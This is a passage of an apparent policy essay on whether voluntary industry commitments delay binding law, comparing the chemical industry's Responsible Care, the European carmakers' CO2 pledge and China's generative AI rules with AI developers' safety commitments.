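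| No effect (q = 0.5) | 50 | 50 + v | 0 |
| The law becomes more likely (q = 0.6) | 50 | 60 + v | −10, so it never pays |
| The law becomes more likely but milder (q = 0.6, and it costs 60) | 50 | 36 + v | 14 |

In the last case, the company gains by helping a law pass, because legislators adopt a version it can accept. Both arguments about promises can therefore be right, because a promise may bring a law sooner and also make it weaker.

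A company gives up almost nothing by promising to do what it already does. If v is 1, the promise is worth making if it lowers the chance of the law by even slightly more than one percentage point. Many of the 2023 White House commitments were of this kind, so companies had good reason to sign them even if they expected little effect on Congress. They may also have signed to please customers and staff, or because they believed in the commitments, but the formula leaves out these motives.

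### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the US industry's main trade association made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, which carried no real penalty for companies that broke their promises.

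The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but it set no pollution limits. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of the main study.

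*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Federal law already required these plants to report their toxic releases. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They then compared members of Responsible Care with other companies by how far their plants' reported releases differed from this estimate.

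Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where a company's yearly change typically varied by about 0.4. This gap was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that compared each company with its own record. That method is not very informative, however, because it can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than others.

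The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Perhaps the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox contrast this with the US nuclear power industry, whose self-regulation after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had a much better reputation. The industry's own inspectors could pass their findings to the federal regulator, which once ordered a plant to shut down as a result. Responsible Care eventually became stricter too, adding compulsory compliance and audits, according to Basta in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*.

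Governments can also attach a threat to a voluntary programme from the start. In October 1998, US officials invited chemical companies to volunteer widely used chemicals for hazard screening by December 1999. Compulsory testing was the backup for any chemical that nobody volunteered, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry Commits To Screen 2,000 High-Volume Chemicals For Hazards*. Companies could not expect to escape the rule by doing nothing, so the threat that gave them a reason to volunteer remained after promises were made.

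### The carmakers' promise of 1998

The study of Responsible Care measured behaviour and did not test whether the programme delayed a law. The European carmakers' promise is better evidence on delay. The EU wanted new cars to average 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, according to Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*. In 1998 the European manufacturers' association promised 140 grams by 2008. The EU thus accepted a weaker target than its own, with no fines for manufacturers that missed it.

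DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements, gives the starting point as 186 grams in 1995 and the interim target as 165–170 grams in 2003. European manufacturers beat that target, averaging 162.5 grams, but cut only another 5.5 grams over the next four years, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010). Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise with a deadline one year later.

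| Manufacturers | Promise | Result in the target year |
|---|---|---|
| European | 140 g/km by 2008 | 152.3 g/km |
| Japanese | 140 g/km by 2009 | 142.6 g/km |
| Korean | 140 g/km by 2009 | 141.8 g/km |

The European manufacturers achieved about 73% of the cut they had promised (33.7 of 46 grams). The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came very close to theirs, but the Commission notes that the financial crisis helped them in 2009 by changing which cars people bought.

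The Commission did not wait for the deadline. It announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in April 2009. The law set an average of 130 grams, which applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay for every excess gram on every car. In 2015, for example, an excess of 5 grams cost

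€5 + €15 + €25 + (2 × €95) = €235 per car,

or €235 million for a manufacturer that sold a million cars.

Emissions fell faster once the law was coming. European manufacturers cut emissions by 11.9 grams between 2007 and 2009, more than twice as much as in the previous four years. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. The recession also reduced emissions, so not all of the drop was due to the law.

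The promise probably delayed the law and then helped to bring it about. While it ran, the EU had a reason not to legislate. But the promise set a numerical target, a deadline and an agreed test, and the EU published the results, so manufacturers could not dispute that they were behind. Transport & Environment, which campaigned for the law, says that recognition of this failure inspired it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) puts it more mildly, acknowledging progress towards 140 grams but explaining that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 without further measures.

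### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with chemical companies in the 1980s, an accident at one AI developer damages the reputation of all of them. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want promises from careless ones, which in turn have a reason to pass themselves off as careful. Safety frameworks, like Responsible Care, also let each company set its own targets.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. King and Lenox could test the chemical programme because federal law forced every plant to report its releases, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model, so signatories of the White House commitments could fall well short of their aims without a figure like 152.3 to show it. If the carmakers' failure led to a law because it was so visible, vague AI promises are less likely to lead to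 one.

Delay may also do more harm with AI. Extra emissions from cars add up gradually, and a later law can still reduce the total, but a single AI-assisted attack could do most of its damage before any law took effect. Eleven years is also a long time in this industry; ChatGPT was only four years old in December 2026.

Other differences favour the AI promises. The carmakers promised a collective average, so no single company was clearly to blame for missing it, whereas AI developers have usually made promises individually. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. The nuclear industry had that advantage too, but AI developers are racing each other, while nuclear companies faced little competition because governments regulated the electricity market.

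Governments also requested many of the AI promises, while the theory of pre-emption is about companies acting to keep government out. Officials who ask for a promise may intend it as a temporary measure, as Biden's officials did, but the planned law may still not pass if interest fades or the government changes.

### China's rules came before the promises

China regulated generative AI without first asking developers for a national set of promises. Its Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT and 25 days after the first White House commitments.

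Companies probably still influenced the final text. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April and took comments for a month. Sun and Zeng compare the draft with the final text in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and think several changes probably came from comments by legal experts and companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), writing for a Chinese law firm, also say the regulator revised the draft substantially after public feedback.

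| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Services for "the public", without a definition | Services for the public in China; organisations that only develop AI or use it internally are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent it from recurring within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
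| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Serious violations | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service |

Most of these changes favoured companies, so passing a rule first did not stop them from shaping it. Removing the fine mattered less than it may seem, because the maximum was only about $14,000, the power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat, and companies can still be fined under other Chinese laws.

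Filing is the duty with the clearest results. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Digital Policy Alert reported that the regulator listed another 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Chinese officials have also punished companies over AI, but sometimes under different rules. In April 2026 they took action against three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

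The measures barely address the dangers that AI company leaders discuss with presidents. They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion, alongside more familiar rules on privacy, fraud and intellectual property. They don't require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. They also exempt internal development, so they probably wouldn't cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in a company's own tests.

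Later Chinese rules have covered other harms. For example, providers of AI companions must assess the safety of their services before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. For frontier risks, though, China has also used voluntary promises. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments that included red-teaming.

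China's experience weakens the claim that governments need voluntary promises in order to experiment. Sheehan describes how Chinese regulators often issue a rule quickly, see what works and then replace it with a better one. They can do this because agencies can write binding rules without a legislative vote. The early rules are often vague, though, which leaves officials with a lot of discretion. Congress cannot revise a law nearly as easily, so the argument for trying voluntary measures first is stronger in the United States than in a country where an agency can already make and amend rules.

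### Why the AI record cannot settle the question

To know whether a promise delayed a law, we would need to know what would have happened without the promise. This is p in the formula above, and nobody can observe it. Congress passed no frontier safety law after the 2023 commitments, but this may be because the commitments removed the pressure for one or because Congress couldn't have agreed on a law in any case.

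The number of cases is too small to average out such doubts. Suppose that five governments obtain promises, and two of them later pass laws. If promises reduce the chance of a law to 0.2, the probability of exactly this result is

10 × 0.2² × 0.8³ ≈ 20%.

If promises have no effect and the chance stays at 0.5, the probability is about 31%. The result would be only one and a half times as likely under one theory as under the other. Even this overstates the difference, because the calculation assumes that the governments act independently. New York copied much of California's law, and British ministers delayed their bill partly to align with Washington.

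The causation may also be reversed, with governments asking for promises because they see little chance of passing a law. Promises and missing laws would then appear together even if the promises had no effect. The EU already had a draft AI law before the main promises existed, so we can infer little about the effect of promises from its success in legislating.

In the same period, elections replaced the governments that had obtained the first promises in Britain and the United States. The Hugging Face attack came in July 2026, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September. If Congress passes a law in 2027, supporters of voluntary promises can argue that years of testing prepared the way, critics can argue that it took a series of hacking incidents, and both could be partly right.

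Documents can show how companies used their promises, which dates alone cannot. OpenAI cited its voluntary practices in its 2022 paper for EU officials and its 2025 letter to California's governor. These documents are good evidence that a company has tried to use promises to limit binding rules, but they do not show that officials would have written stricter rules if the company had promised nothing.
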